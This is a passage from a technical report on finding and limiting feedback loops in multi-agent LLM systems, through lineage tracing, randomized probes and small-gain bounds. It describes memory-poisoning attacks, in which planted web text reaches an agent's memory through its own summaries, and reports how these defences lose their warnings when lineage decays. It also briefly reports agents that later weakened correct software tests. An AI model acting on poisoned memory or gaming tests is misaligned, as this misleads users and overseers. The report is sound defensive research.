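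The two goals can also conflict. When an agent repeats its work because the store has changed, it reads what another agent has just written, which reopens the path that the snapshot had closed. The builder should allow this for the travel date, since the new date came from the user. But in the case of the analyst and the summarizer, the new text may paraphrase the analyst's own finding, and then it's safer to keep the old snapshot until the run ends.

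## The case for tracing where information came from

Lineage tracing covers only what agents actually read, while a search of the influence graph covers everything they could read, including files in a shared folder that they never open. Whenever an agent writes something, the system records which earlier items the agent had read. These records reveal a loop when an agent reads something that descends from its own earlier work.

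A loop can do harm only if information travels around it. If the system records each step the information takes, engineers can see which of the many possible loops are real. The records also help with repairs. When somebody deletes the copper system's note about the newsletter, an engineer can follow the links forward from the note to find every log, briefing and later note derived from it.

### What a lineage record contains

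A basic lineage record has four fields: an identifier for the item, the agent that produced it, the run in which it was produced, and its parents, which are the earlier items the agent used to make it. Since parents always exist before their children, the links between them cannot form a cycle. As the system runs, these links record part of the unrolled graph.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity uses some entities and generates others. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. In the copper system, the note is an entity, the first week's check is the activity that used the draft and generated the note, and the checker is the agent. PROV can also link an entity directly to the one it was derived from, as the parent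 field does.

The builder has to decide what counts as a parent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that only influence it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. To find loops, the system needs to record influence, so the parents should include everything the agent had in its context, even if the agent doesn't cite it.

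### The ancestor check

When an agent reads an item, the system follows the parent links back until it reaches items without parents. If the same agent produced any item along the way, the system flags the read. Since the declared graph is acyclic, each flag means that information has already travelled around a hidden loop.

To count the trips, the system can keep a number for each agent a and item i:

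t_a(i) = (1 if a produced i, otherwise 0) + the largest t_a(p) among the parents p of i

The second term is zero for an item without parents. When agent a reads item i, t_a(i) is the number of trips on the longest path. If an agent writes several items in a row before handing over its work, those items should count as one. The system can calculate these numbers as it saves each item, so a read needs only a lookup. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a security design, uses a similar count. It walks backward from a tool call and finds the longest chain of untrusted retrievals behind each value.

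These are the records for the first two runs of the copper system:

```
item          producer    run   parents
newsletter1   (outside)   1     none
prices1       (outside)   1     none
figures1      collector   1     newsletter1, prices1
draft1        writer      1     figures1
note1         checker     1     draft1
newsletter2   (outside)   2     none
prices2       (outside)   2     none
figures2      collector   2     newsletter2, prices2, note1
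draft2        writer      2     figures2
note2         checker     2     draft2
```

In the third run, the collector relies on the newsletter enough to skip the exchange prices. Its share of outside evidence is the fraction of the items it reads that have no ancestor inside the system.

| Run | What the collector reads | Most trips | Share from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | newsletter1, prices1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
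| 2 | newsletter2, prices2, note1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | newsletter3, note1, note2 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

In run 3, note2 traces back through draft2, figures2, note1 and draft1 to figures1. The collector produced both sets of figures, so the count is two. The falling share of outside information is a useful warning because each briefing may still look normal.

The two notes also seem to confirm each other. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) propose a test for such false corroboration. It treats two items as independent only if each has at least one recognized original source and the two sets of sources do not overlap. Both notes descend from newsletter1 and prices1, so they fail the test. The rule is strict, because even one unimportant shared source is enough to fail it. He and Yu's test program does not search the full lineage graph, so their experiments provide little evidence of how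 well the rule works in practice.

The table still understates the loop. It counts newsletter3 as outside evidence, although the collector chose it because of the notes. Recording the search query as a parent of the article would fix this but reduce the outside share to zero, even though the article's text came from outside. A better record would have two types of link, one for content and one for selection. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents an auditing tool for agents, similarly distinguishes text that an agent passes on from text that affects its decisions.

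### How repeated storage amplifies a claim

An experiment in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how tracking lineage can help. The researchers gave an agent 190 questions and planted a wrong answer to each in its memory. In the first version, the agent stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it also saved a new record derived from the answer after each retrieval, so one claim became seven records. The agent then received the same verified correction in every version.

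The results were similar in four memory systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first row is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the retrieved material came from the wrong answer.

| | Stored once, or also read six times | Read and saved again six times |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence of the wrong answer before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Final answers that repeated it | 0% | 20–23% |
| Correct final answers | 98% | 64–68% |

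Reading alone made no difference, so the damage came from writing back. The damage also lasted, with the wrong answer's prominence staying between 0.65 and 0.69 over 30 further queries with no new writes.

Li and colleagues then used lineage to fix this. Each record inherited its parent's family label. The agent saw at most one record per family, and none from a family that a verified correction had replaced. They also told the agent to prefer verified facts. Average accuracy across the read-only and write-back versions rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6.

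Removing the descendants using only the family and correction rules left DeepSeek's accuracy at 63.7%, worse than with no treatment, because the model often had nothing to replace the old answer. Supplying the verified fact raised accuracy to 91.2%. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The experiment therefore shows how much good lineage can help when outside evidence is available. It doesn't show how reliably a real system would record lineage, because the benchmark supplied correct family labels.

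### MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared memory that uses lineage to decide what agents may read and do. Its graph has eight types of node, including agents, tools, memories and actions, and ten types of edge, such as "derived_from", "written_by" and "used_for_action". When an agent writes a memory, the record lists the memories the agent retrieved and the sources it could see. Normally, only agents with access to all those sources may read the new memory.

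MAP-Graph ranks memories by relevance multiplied by trust. Trust is a product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

trust = S × I × F × P × V × A

- S is the lowest trust rating of any source in the memory's ancestry.
- I starts at 1. The system multiplies it by 0.25 if the ancestry includes anything untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 for anything private, and by 0.15 for anything revoked.
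- F falls with each rewriting step, but never below 0.35.
- P is 1 if the agent has permission to read the memory and 0 if not.
- V rises slightly with each highly trusted ancestor.
- A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory, normally 0.95.

If S is 0.8, F is 0.9, A is 0.95 and the other factors are 1, trust is 0.68. One untrusted ancestor lowers it to 0.17. Before an agent acts, MAP-Graph requires trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a memory with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

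Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software engineering and research, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One comparison system had the same labels on each memory but no access to that memory's ancestors.

| Result | Labels without ancestry | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Exactly the right decision | 46.4% | 72.7% |
| Forbidden actions carried out | 20.8% | 1.5% |
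| Forbidden actions in tasks with poisoned memories | 36.4% | 0% |

The success figure is generous because any safe intervention counts as a success when the right decision was not to act. MAP-Graph's advantage also varied by model. With GLM-4-9B on a smaller set of tasks, the comparison system had a higher success rate (88.9% against 86.3%), although MAP-Graph made the exact right decision more often.

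MAP-Graph's main limitation for studying feedback is that it clears its memory after every task, so the tests contain no loops across runs. It does not check whether a reader produced an ancestor of what it is reading, although the "derived_from" and "written_by" links contain the information needed to do so. Its F factor would weaken a looping claim a little each time around the loop, because every rewriting step lowers F by at least 0.03 until F reaches its minimum.

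### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses attacks that pass through an agent's own summaries. An attacker puts text on a web page, the agent summarizes it into memory, and weeks later the agent acts on the summary. A digital signature proves only that the agent wrote the summary, not where the content came from.

Each MemLineage entry has a signature, its writer, a trust level, its parents and a weight from 0 to 1 for each parent's influence. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A derived entry c takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

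trust(c) = the largest trust(p) among parents p with weight above τ

An entry with no such parent counts as trusted. The agent can still read entries with untrusted ancestors, but the system refuses sensitive actions, such as sending money, that rely on them. The simplest way to set the weights is to assign 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each parent's influence. Saving an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, not counting any extra model call.

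In scripted tests, Ouyang and Hou compared the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry signed by the agent | Agent's summary of the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tests used no language model, so they confirm that the rule works as designed when the lineage is correct. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence, and MemLineage let none through. GPT-5.4-mini attempted it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence, and MemLineage again let none through.

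The rule fails when the lineage is incomplete. Suppose the second model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each further link 0.7 times the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.30, the warning remains after one summary but is lost by the fifth. It is also lost if an agent omits a parent. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction that a user had saved directly.

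MemLineage treats outside text as the danger, but in a feedback loop outside text is often the best evidence available. MemLineage would flag the exchange prices as well as the newsletter. A team looking for loops could keep the same records but search them for the reading agent's own earlier output.

### Detecting cycles in execution traces

Many systems log every step but keep no lineage. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025), George, Ray and colleagues at IBM Research India tried to find cycles in such logs. They built a stock-market assistant with a supervisor, a search agent and a stock agent, and gave it 525 questions under each of three system prompts. This produced 1,575 traces, each a log of one run.

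The researchers labelled 57 traces as containing a bad cycle. In these, the agent either hit the limit on repeated steps or kept regenerating information that it already had. Repetition that made progress counted as healthy. They compared four detectors:

- The first counts how often one operation starts another, and flags a trace if any count is unusually high.
- The second puts the steps in order of time and looks for sequences of at least three steps that repeat unusually often.
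- The third converts each step's output into a list of numbers, and flags a trace if two steps with the same parent have very similar outputs.
- The combined method looks for repeated sequences first, then checks similarity to confirm them.

Precision is the share of flagged traces that contain a bad cycle, and recall is the share of bad cycles that the method finds.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
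|---|---|---|
| Repeated links | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Combined | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The combined method found about 49 of the 57 bad cycles, with about 30 false alarms, a large improvement over either of its parts. Its overall accuracy of 98% is less impressive, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 96%. George and colleagues also report results from the best settings for each method on this one dataset, so results on another application might well be worse. Many of the similarity test's false alarms came from share prices, because the test can rate two companies' price histories as similar even when they differ a lot.

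These methods find repeated work, but work can repeat without a feedback loop. An agent that requests the same share price three times wastes money, but its answers may not affect any earlier agent. The copper system does have a loop, but each agent works once per run, so a single trace contains no repeated sequence of agents. Comparing traces from different weeks doesn't reveal the loop either, because the same sequence would recur every week even without the notes.

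Logs can also help reconstruct some missing lineage. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, link an earlier output to a later tool call when an identifier such as a web address or file name matches uniquely. They note that such a link records reuse of the text but does not prove that the earlier output caused the later call. This method would catch a note that contains the newsletter's web address but miss one that recommends "the usual trade source".

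### When agents rewrite text

The main objection to lineage is that agents constantly rewrite what they read. Older security tools label a piece of data and follow the label through a program's memory. *Ghost in the Agent* explains that this does not work for language models, which paraphrase, summarize and translate, so the tool has no fixed value to follow.

Recording an item's parents when it is written avoids part of this problem, because the link does not depend on the wording. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) shows in a formal model that attackers can evade any defence that infers an item's origin from its content, and that recording origins at the time of writing is necessary for security. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that a summary, accurate or not, remains traceable if it keeps pointers to its sources and the system archives those sources.

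In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare their memory system with ten others and list three that discard provenance. Mem0 loses provenance when it updates a fact, Memobase deletes its sources, and Mastra's system keeps no provenance after it condenses its log. Zhu and Wu work at Zero Labs, which makes their system and competes with these products.

Even when a system keeps links to sources, they may be the wrong ones. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) introduce DerivAudit, which checks whether a memory follows from the history available when an agent wrote it. They audited 400 memory writes based on two sets of long conversations. Two language models independently judged each memory, first against the passages the agent had cited, then with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the history.

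| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Memories with insufficient citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |

More than a quarter of the memories relied on evidence that the writer had not cited. A lineage graph built from citations would lack those parents, and the ancestor check could miss a loop that passed through them. This is a reason to automatically record everything in the agent's context.

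Even a complete list of parents doesn't show that a memory is right. After the wider search, 17% to 21% of the memories remained unsupported, though the search may have missed support for some of them. In one memory, a person was already building a sports academy, but in the conversations that person only hoped to found one.

Liu and Zhao also had three models decide which memories to keep. In the most thorough version, the models checked each part of a memory against the wider history and still admitted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported memories. Seeing more history helped them keep valid memories, but two of the three also admitted more unsupported ones.

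Repeated rewriting increased timing errors. When Qwen3-30B-A3B extracted memories from conversations, 7% had the wrong timing. After four rounds of consolidation, 91% did. The researchers did not hold other conditions constant between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. But a claim in the copper system could easily change from "the mine may close" to "the mine is closing" while every parent link stayed correct.

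Lineage also can't be traced beyond the records. If a trade blog rewrites the team's briefing, the collector receives an article with no recorded parents. The system counts the article as outside evidence, so the loop increases the measured share of outside evidence.

### When everything descends from everything

Recording every possible parent creates the opposite problem. In the copper system's second run, the collector reads note1, which descends from the collector's own figures. The writer then reads figures2, which descends from draft1, and the checker reads draft2, which descends from note1. From then on, every agent gets a flag in every run, so the flags add no information beyond what a search of the graph would have provided before the system started.

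The trip count doesn't solve this because it follows the longest path, so it keeps rising each week even if the first note no longer has any noticeable effect. A parent link shows that an item was in the agent's context, not that it changed the output. The outside share is more useful because it can fall or recover from one run to the next.

Ouyang and Hou compared a broad flag with a finer rule on 13 actions they constructed, such as bank transfers and emails, in which trusted and untrusted information appeared together. The broad flag blocked a sensitive action whenever anything untrusted was in the context, and it allowed none of the 13. The finer rule traced each detail, such as the recipient or the amount, to its own source. It completed nine actions by using details from trusted sources, and it still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. For the copper system, the equivalent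 would be a lineage record for each figure in the briefing.

Repairs have the same problem, because deleting everything derived from a bad note could also delete months of good work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) therefore checks for independent support before it discards an item. An item that cites a faulty memory can stay if it also cites a tool result that the fault did not affect.

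The check is deliberately lenient. It keeps a whole item if at least one of its sources is unaffected. For example, it keeps a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget even if the unaffected source supports only the destination. Similarly, it could keep a copper briefing because of one official exchange price, even if all the other figures came from the newsletter.

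## The case for testing with deliberate changes

Lineage records don't show whether an item changed what an agent wrote, and they end wherever text leaves the system. An experiment can avoid both limits. The team makes a small deliberate change, called a probe, to an output and checks whether later outputs differ because of it. If they do, the system has a loop, even if nobody knows what path it takes.

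Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed this idea for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. In a large system where many models feed into one another, nobody can foresee every channel through which a model's predictions could return to it, so engineers can't switch all of them off in small experiments. The paper's method doesn't require a list of channels. Engineers add a little random noise to a model's predictions and measure whether the noise affects the model's later predictions.

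*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes how such a channel might appear. A team builds a model that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from how much advertisers pay per click. The team plans to use the model only for offline analysis, but the engineers who choose which ads to show hear about it and start fetching more ads for the queries it rates as commercial. More ads compete, the cost per click rises, and the model rates those queries as even more commercial. The model's builders have no reason to include this path in their diagram.

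### Why correlation is not enough

If copper prices are high this week, they will probably be high next week too. Two successive briefings will then resemble each other whether or not the first affected the second. A lack of correlation doesn't rule out a loop either, because a loop can cancel out a trend.

Random noise avoids this problem because nothing else in the system determines it. A random number that a computer adds to this week's output has no connection with copper prices or the news. If that number predicts next week's output better than chance, this week's published output must have affected next week's. Everyone who uses the output must receive only the noisy version, since the test would miss any feedback from the original.

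### Estimating the loop gain

Let y_t be the output that the model computes for an item at time t. Let y_{t+1}[p] be the next output if the system publishes p at time t, and y_{t+1}[∅] the next output if it has never published anything. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between two possible outcomes:

feedback = y_{t+1}[y_t] − y_{t+1}[∅]

Only one of the two can happen for any item, so nobody can observe the difference directly. The linear model assumes that publishing p adds an amount proportional to p:

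y_{t+1}[p] = y_{t+1}[∅] + βp

Here β is the loop gain over one period. The team now publishes y_t + ν, where ν is random noise with a mean of zero. The next output becomes

y_{t+1} = y_{t+1}[∅] + βy_t + βν

The noise is independent of the first two terms, so its covariance with the next output is β × Var(ν). Dividing by Var(ν) gives an estimate of the gain:

β̂ = Cov(y_{t+1}, ν) / Var(ν)

This is the slope from an ordinary regression of the next output on the noise. With n independent items, its standard error is approximately

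SE = √(V / (nσ²))

where V is the variance of the next output and σ² is the variance of the noise. The estimate gets more precise with more items or more noise, and less precise if the output varies a lot for other reasons.

Much of that other variation can usually be predicted from the current output. The team can predict each next output from the current one and regress only the prediction error on the noise. This reduces V to the variance that the prediction leaves unexplained.

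### How many cases a test needs

A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of finding a loop of a given size (80% power). The gain then has to be about 2.80 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × V / (β²σ²) ≈ 7.85 × V / (β²σ²)

Suppose the output variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true gain is 0.05. Then

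n ≈ 7.85 × 1 / (0.0025 × 0.01) ≈ 314,000

If conditioning on the current output leaves a variance of 0.1, about 31,000 cases are enough. Stronger loops need far fewer:

| True gain | Cases needed, V = 1 | Cases needed, V = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 314,000 | 31,400 |
| 0.2 | 19,600 | 1,960 |
| 0.5 | 3,140 | 314 |

A search engine can collect these numbers quickly, but the copper team produces only one briefing a week. At that rate, even the easiest case in the table would take six years, so the team needs larger probes.

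A test that detects no feedback still limits how large the gain could be. With 314,000 cases and V = 1, the standard error is about 0.018, so an estimate near zero rules out gains much above 0.035 for the output and delay tested. Neither a graph search nor a lineage record provides such a limit.

### Nonlinear feedback and the search-engine pilot

Feedback is often not proportional to the output. If a search page features every result that scores above a threshold, feedback jumps at that threshold. For such cases, Wager and colleagues replace βp with an unknown function f(p) and proceed as follows:

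- Publish the outputs with noise added.
- Estimate μ(y), the average next output for items whose current output is y.
- Find the function f that best explains what μ leaves over:

y_{t+1} − μ(y_t) ≈ f(y_t + ν) − (average of f(y_t + noise) over all possible noise)

The noise pushes some items near the threshold over it and leaves similar items below, so the difference between them shows the jump. Because the method relies on such differences, it can't detect feedback that raises every output by the same amount. It also assumes that feedback adds to what the output would otherwise have been.

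The pilot used a real search-engine classifier that was about to be connected more closely to other models, but the feedback was artificial. Wager and colleagues created it by applying about half a dozen rules to historical logs. Each rule increased one of the classifier's inputs if that input was already high and the previous prediction was positive. They used half of their roughly 100,000 data points to simulate feedback over five periods, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though the rules broke the additive assumption. The method was also accurate in six simpler simulations, including one without feedback.

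The pilot therefore shows that the method can recover a known loop from realistic data, but not that it has found an unknown one in a live system.

### Withholding memory writes

When an agent's output is text, a team can randomize whether it reaches a store and later measure a number, such as the share of the collector's figures that come from the newsletter. This avoids having to change the text itself by a set amount, such as 0.1, which is only possible with numbers.

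In the copper system, one could toss a coin to decide whether to save each of the checker's notes. If saving a note changes the later measure by d standard deviations, the test needs about 31.4/d² notes in total. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation would take 31 weeks. The test could still miss a real loop, because old notes stay in the file and may keep the collector relying on the newsletter whether or not the new note is saved.

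Randomly withholding writes to look for unknown loops is a proposal that researchers apparently haven't yet tried with language-model agents. They have, however, removed or changed what agents stored and watched the effect:

- *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) split agents' runs at the same point and continued them with different memory files. Erasing the files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting files from another task lowered it by 11.5.
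- *Is this machine playing?* (2026) deleted every mention of one technique, shattering rocks to make building blocks, from an agent's own notes. The number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its scores on three other goals did not change.
- Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, compared sessions with and without memory in six frontier models. Notes that agents wrote while legitimately repairing outdated software tests led them to weaken correct tests later.

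In these experiments, an agent's earlier writing affected its later behaviour, which is the basic requirement for a loop. But the researchers already knew which store carried the effect, so the experiments don't show that the approach can find an unknown path.

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) randomly removed stored memories, but 52.2% of the removals left the retrieved text unchanged and so tested nothing. They therefore randomized retrieval instead, reserving a few places in the model's context for memories drawn with known probabilities. The chance of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one rose from 0.54 to 0.66.

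They wanted to know which memories are useful, and a test for loops would need one more step. Forcing an agent to read an old note can produce an effect that would never occur in normal operation. Behnam and Wang's formula provides the correction:

effect of a memory = probability of retrieval × effect if retrieved

If a note changes the output by one unit when the agent reads it, but the agent retrieves it only 2% of the time, its average effect is 0.02 units.

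Withholding notes also makes the system behave unusually. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing steps from an agent's run and favors having the agent redo them. Another proposal, adapted from that approach, is to have the checker write two notes about the same draft and save one at random. This would reduce quality only slightly because both notes are normal outputs, but it would reveal little if the notes had almost the same content.

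### Inserting marked facts

A team can also add an unusual but harmless detail to an output and search for it in later inputs. For example, the copper briefing might mention an obscure, true fact about a mine's history. If the fact is rare enough, finding it even once in a later input is strong evidence of a path from output back to input, because the collector is unlikely to have found it elsewhere. This test doesn't measure how much the path influences the agent's decisions.

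Software can mark text in a similar way. *Ghost in the Agent* describes adding a unique code to an agent's tool results and looking for that code in the agent's later actions. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which uses markers to trace agents to their owners, more than 60% of visible markers survived when a language model extracted a web page's content. If a path had three such steps and each preserved 60% of markers, only about 22% would return. Filters that remove identifier-like text reduce the share further. A fact in ordinary words would pass such a filter and might survive rewriting better, but this needs testing.

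*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) follows claims through a simulated web. Agents search it, discuss what they find and publish articles, which other agents may read in later rounds. The researchers can see when a claim from one agent's article enters another agent's judgement, whereas a team working on the real web would see only the claims that came back to its agents.

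False facts can do harm if they spread beyond the test. A researcher posted two reports about an invented disease, bixonimania, on a preprint server to test whether AI would recognize it as fake. Chatbots began to describe it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers then cited the preprints as genuine in a journal article, which the journal later retracted. A marked fact should therefore be true, or stay in a store that the team can clean.

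### Replaying a run with one item changed

In a replay, the team restores the system to an earlier point, changes one stored item and reruns everything after that point. Xiao and colleagues used this approach with two known paths in their two-by-two experiment on memory and questions.

The team can't save time by reusing recorded outputs. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) replaced the model partway through software-repair tasks. After an early replacement, only 3% to 8% of the recorded later states still matched what actually happened. Even reruns with the same model diverged from the original in 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the setup. Without unchanged reruns as a control, the team could easily mistake ordinary variation for feedback.

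Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, subtract this variation:

effect = disagreement between the two versions − average disagreement within each version

In one experiment, researchers altered stored records of an agent's past actions and their scores, rebuilt the memory and asked the agent the same question. Swapping scores between actions changed the agent's decisions, but moving intact records to other positions did not. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a placebo for a similar purpose. It continues the run five times after a changed action and five times after the original one.

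A team may also want to test an irrelevant item in place of the stored one, as a placebo, in case adding any text at all affects the agent. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave models an irrelevant memory about houseplants, which had no detectable effect on the sources they cited. Some relevant memories changed citations by about 35 points compared with the houseplant memory.

A restored system may differ from the original even when the saved files are identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment with random tool failures. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 states at a failure rate of 5%, and in 20 at a rate of 20%, because the saved files did not record the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restored copies always agreed with one another,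 so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the fault.

Replays also leave out people's reactions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a new model writes routine emails as reliably as the old one and difficult emails more reliably, so it does at least as well on the same requests. But its better first answers encourage people to ask for harder emails, and over two rounds of live use its success rate is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the old model. A replay would miss this effect because the recorded requests are fixed.

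### When test cases affect each other

A comparison between treated and untreated cases is unreliable if they share a store. Suppose the copper team produces briefings for 50 clients and keeps the notes from half of the briefings out of the file that every collector reads. Every collector still reads the notes from the other half, so the two groups may look alike even though the notes strongly affect both.

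Online platforms have the same problem. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives an example in which one recommendation algorithm promotes recent posts, and the resulting clicks also train the algorithm it is competing against. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this interference in a field experiment on a system with millions of users. One remedy is to give each group its own data, but the results are less precise because each group has less of it. Another is to randomize whole clusters of users instead of individuals. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the data together and reweights it during training, which works if the weights are accurate, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a file of notes.

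An agent team could give each client a separate store and randomize the stores. The sample size is then the number of stores, not the number of briefings. By the formula for correlated sources, 100 briefings from one store are worth about nine independent ones if their correlation is 0.1. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, also treat each group of interacting agents as one case. In their experiment, the agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted after 30 rounds of conversation. Agents that wrote alone shifted about three quarters as much, so conversation may not be the main cause. Each group still counts as one case, because its agents share the same conversation, including its chance events.

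Test systems can also have hidden loops. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that one benchmark's scoring code let supposedly separate attempts overwrite each other's files. Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* that a rerun of their test could retrieve stored traces from earlier runs for all 100 questions. When they corrected this, the score on one dataset fell from 0.2949 to 0.2282.

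Son and colleagues then cleared the store between conditions and compared the system with and without memory on eight pairs of tests. Memory changed accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6. Clearing the store made the comparison valid, but it also removed most of what memory could have carried, so the system could retrieve anything for only 24% of questions. To test a loop across runs, a team has to start each copy of the system with a clean store and then let that copy keep its own memory.

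### Slow loops, rare loops and costs

The regression above covers only one period ahead, but a briefing might take two months to return through a website. The team can keep a permanent record of the noise and test it against outputs at several later dates. It must then allow for the extra false alarms, because eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Researchers who study lasting effects in experiments often assume a limit on how long they persist, as *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) notes, but nobody knows that limit for a hidden loop.

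Running the test longer may not help either. In Li's simplified model, users respond to a chatbot and the chatbot responds to them. If the product of the strengths of these two responses is below 1, the variance of the estimate falls as the conversation gets longer. At 1, the variance grows in proportion to the conversation's length, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Adding separate copies of the system is therefore a better way to study a strong loop than running a few copies for longer.

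Detecting rare loops takes very large samples because the runs in which nothing happens dilute the average. If saving a note changes the later output by one standard deviation but the path is active in only a tenth of runs, the average effect is a tenth as large and the test needs a hundred times as many cases, or about 3,140. If the path is active in one run in a hundred, the test needs about 314,000. Testing with marked facts takes a much smaller sample. If 1% of marked facts come back, using 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one return.

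Noise also makes the published outputs worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* simulated a year of weekly predictions and used the estimated feedback to correct them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked best. At 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as without any correction, and at 1.3 the noise itself degraded the predictions too much.

The copper team can't deliberately put wrong prices in a briefing that people trade on. It could randomize choices where either option is acceptable, such as which of two accurate reports to mention first. But if the traders ignore the order of reports and would act on a false claim, this test might miss a loop that mainly carries errors.

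A positive result doesn't show where the loop runs. To find out, the team can repeat the test with one suspected path closed at a time. If closing a path makes the effect disappear, the team can cut that path. If two paths carry the same information, the effect may disappear only when both are closed.

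## The case for limiting loops without finding them all

Probes can reveal loops that the graph doesn't show, but a slow or rare loop may take thousands of cases to find. A builder can instead accept that some loops will stay hidden and design the system so that errors fade as they go around them. An error can circulate through a store only if later runs read it, repeat it and save the result. If the builder limits these steps for every stored item, the limits also apply to loops nobody has found.

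Email has relied on this idea for decades. Mail servers stop messages that circulate among machines whose owners have never compared their settings.

### How many new errors each error causes

Suppose the copper system's checker saves a false note. Five later runs read it, half of them repeat the error, and the system saves 60% of the repeated errors as new notes. On average, the first error leads to

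5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5

new ones. This is the loop gain, measured in stored errors. Each new error leads to another 1.5, so the errors spread. If only three runs read each note, the gain is

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

and the errors die out. The expected total, counting the first error, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses the same formula to count how many agents end up with authority to act when agents create other agents.

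| Gain | Expected new errors in the tenth round of copying | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |

Lowering the gain well below 1 is worthwhile, since going from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents four fifths of the errors. Errors also die out slowly when the gain is close to 1. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models coding agents that save their own skills, gives an upper limit on the chance that copying continues. For one error with a gain of 0.9, the chance of any new copies in the twentieth round is at most 0.9²⁰, or 12%. When the gain is above 1, errors are likely to spread, but in the first example a single error still has about a 32% chance of dying out by luck.

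These calculations assume that copies act independently and that the rates stay constant, but neither assumption is quite true. A run that reads three copies of an error may repeat it only once, which lowers the gain, but the apparent agreement may also make the agent more likely to accept the error. Wang and colleagues note that the probabilities they use for reproducing an error may change with what the memory contains and how the agent retrieves from it.

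An average can also hide a loop that grows. Suppose half of the notes are about prices and are each read five times, while the rest are read once. The average is three reads, which gives an average gain of 0.9. But errors about prices mostly lead to more errors about prices, and their gain is 1.5.

### The small-gain theorem

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes stable, has a general version of this condition. George Zames proved the small-gain theorem in 1966. Take two components, A and B, that feed into each other and are each stable on their own. Let γ_A be the largest factor by which A can magnify a change in its input, and γ_B the same for B. The loop is stable if

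γ_A × γ_B < 1

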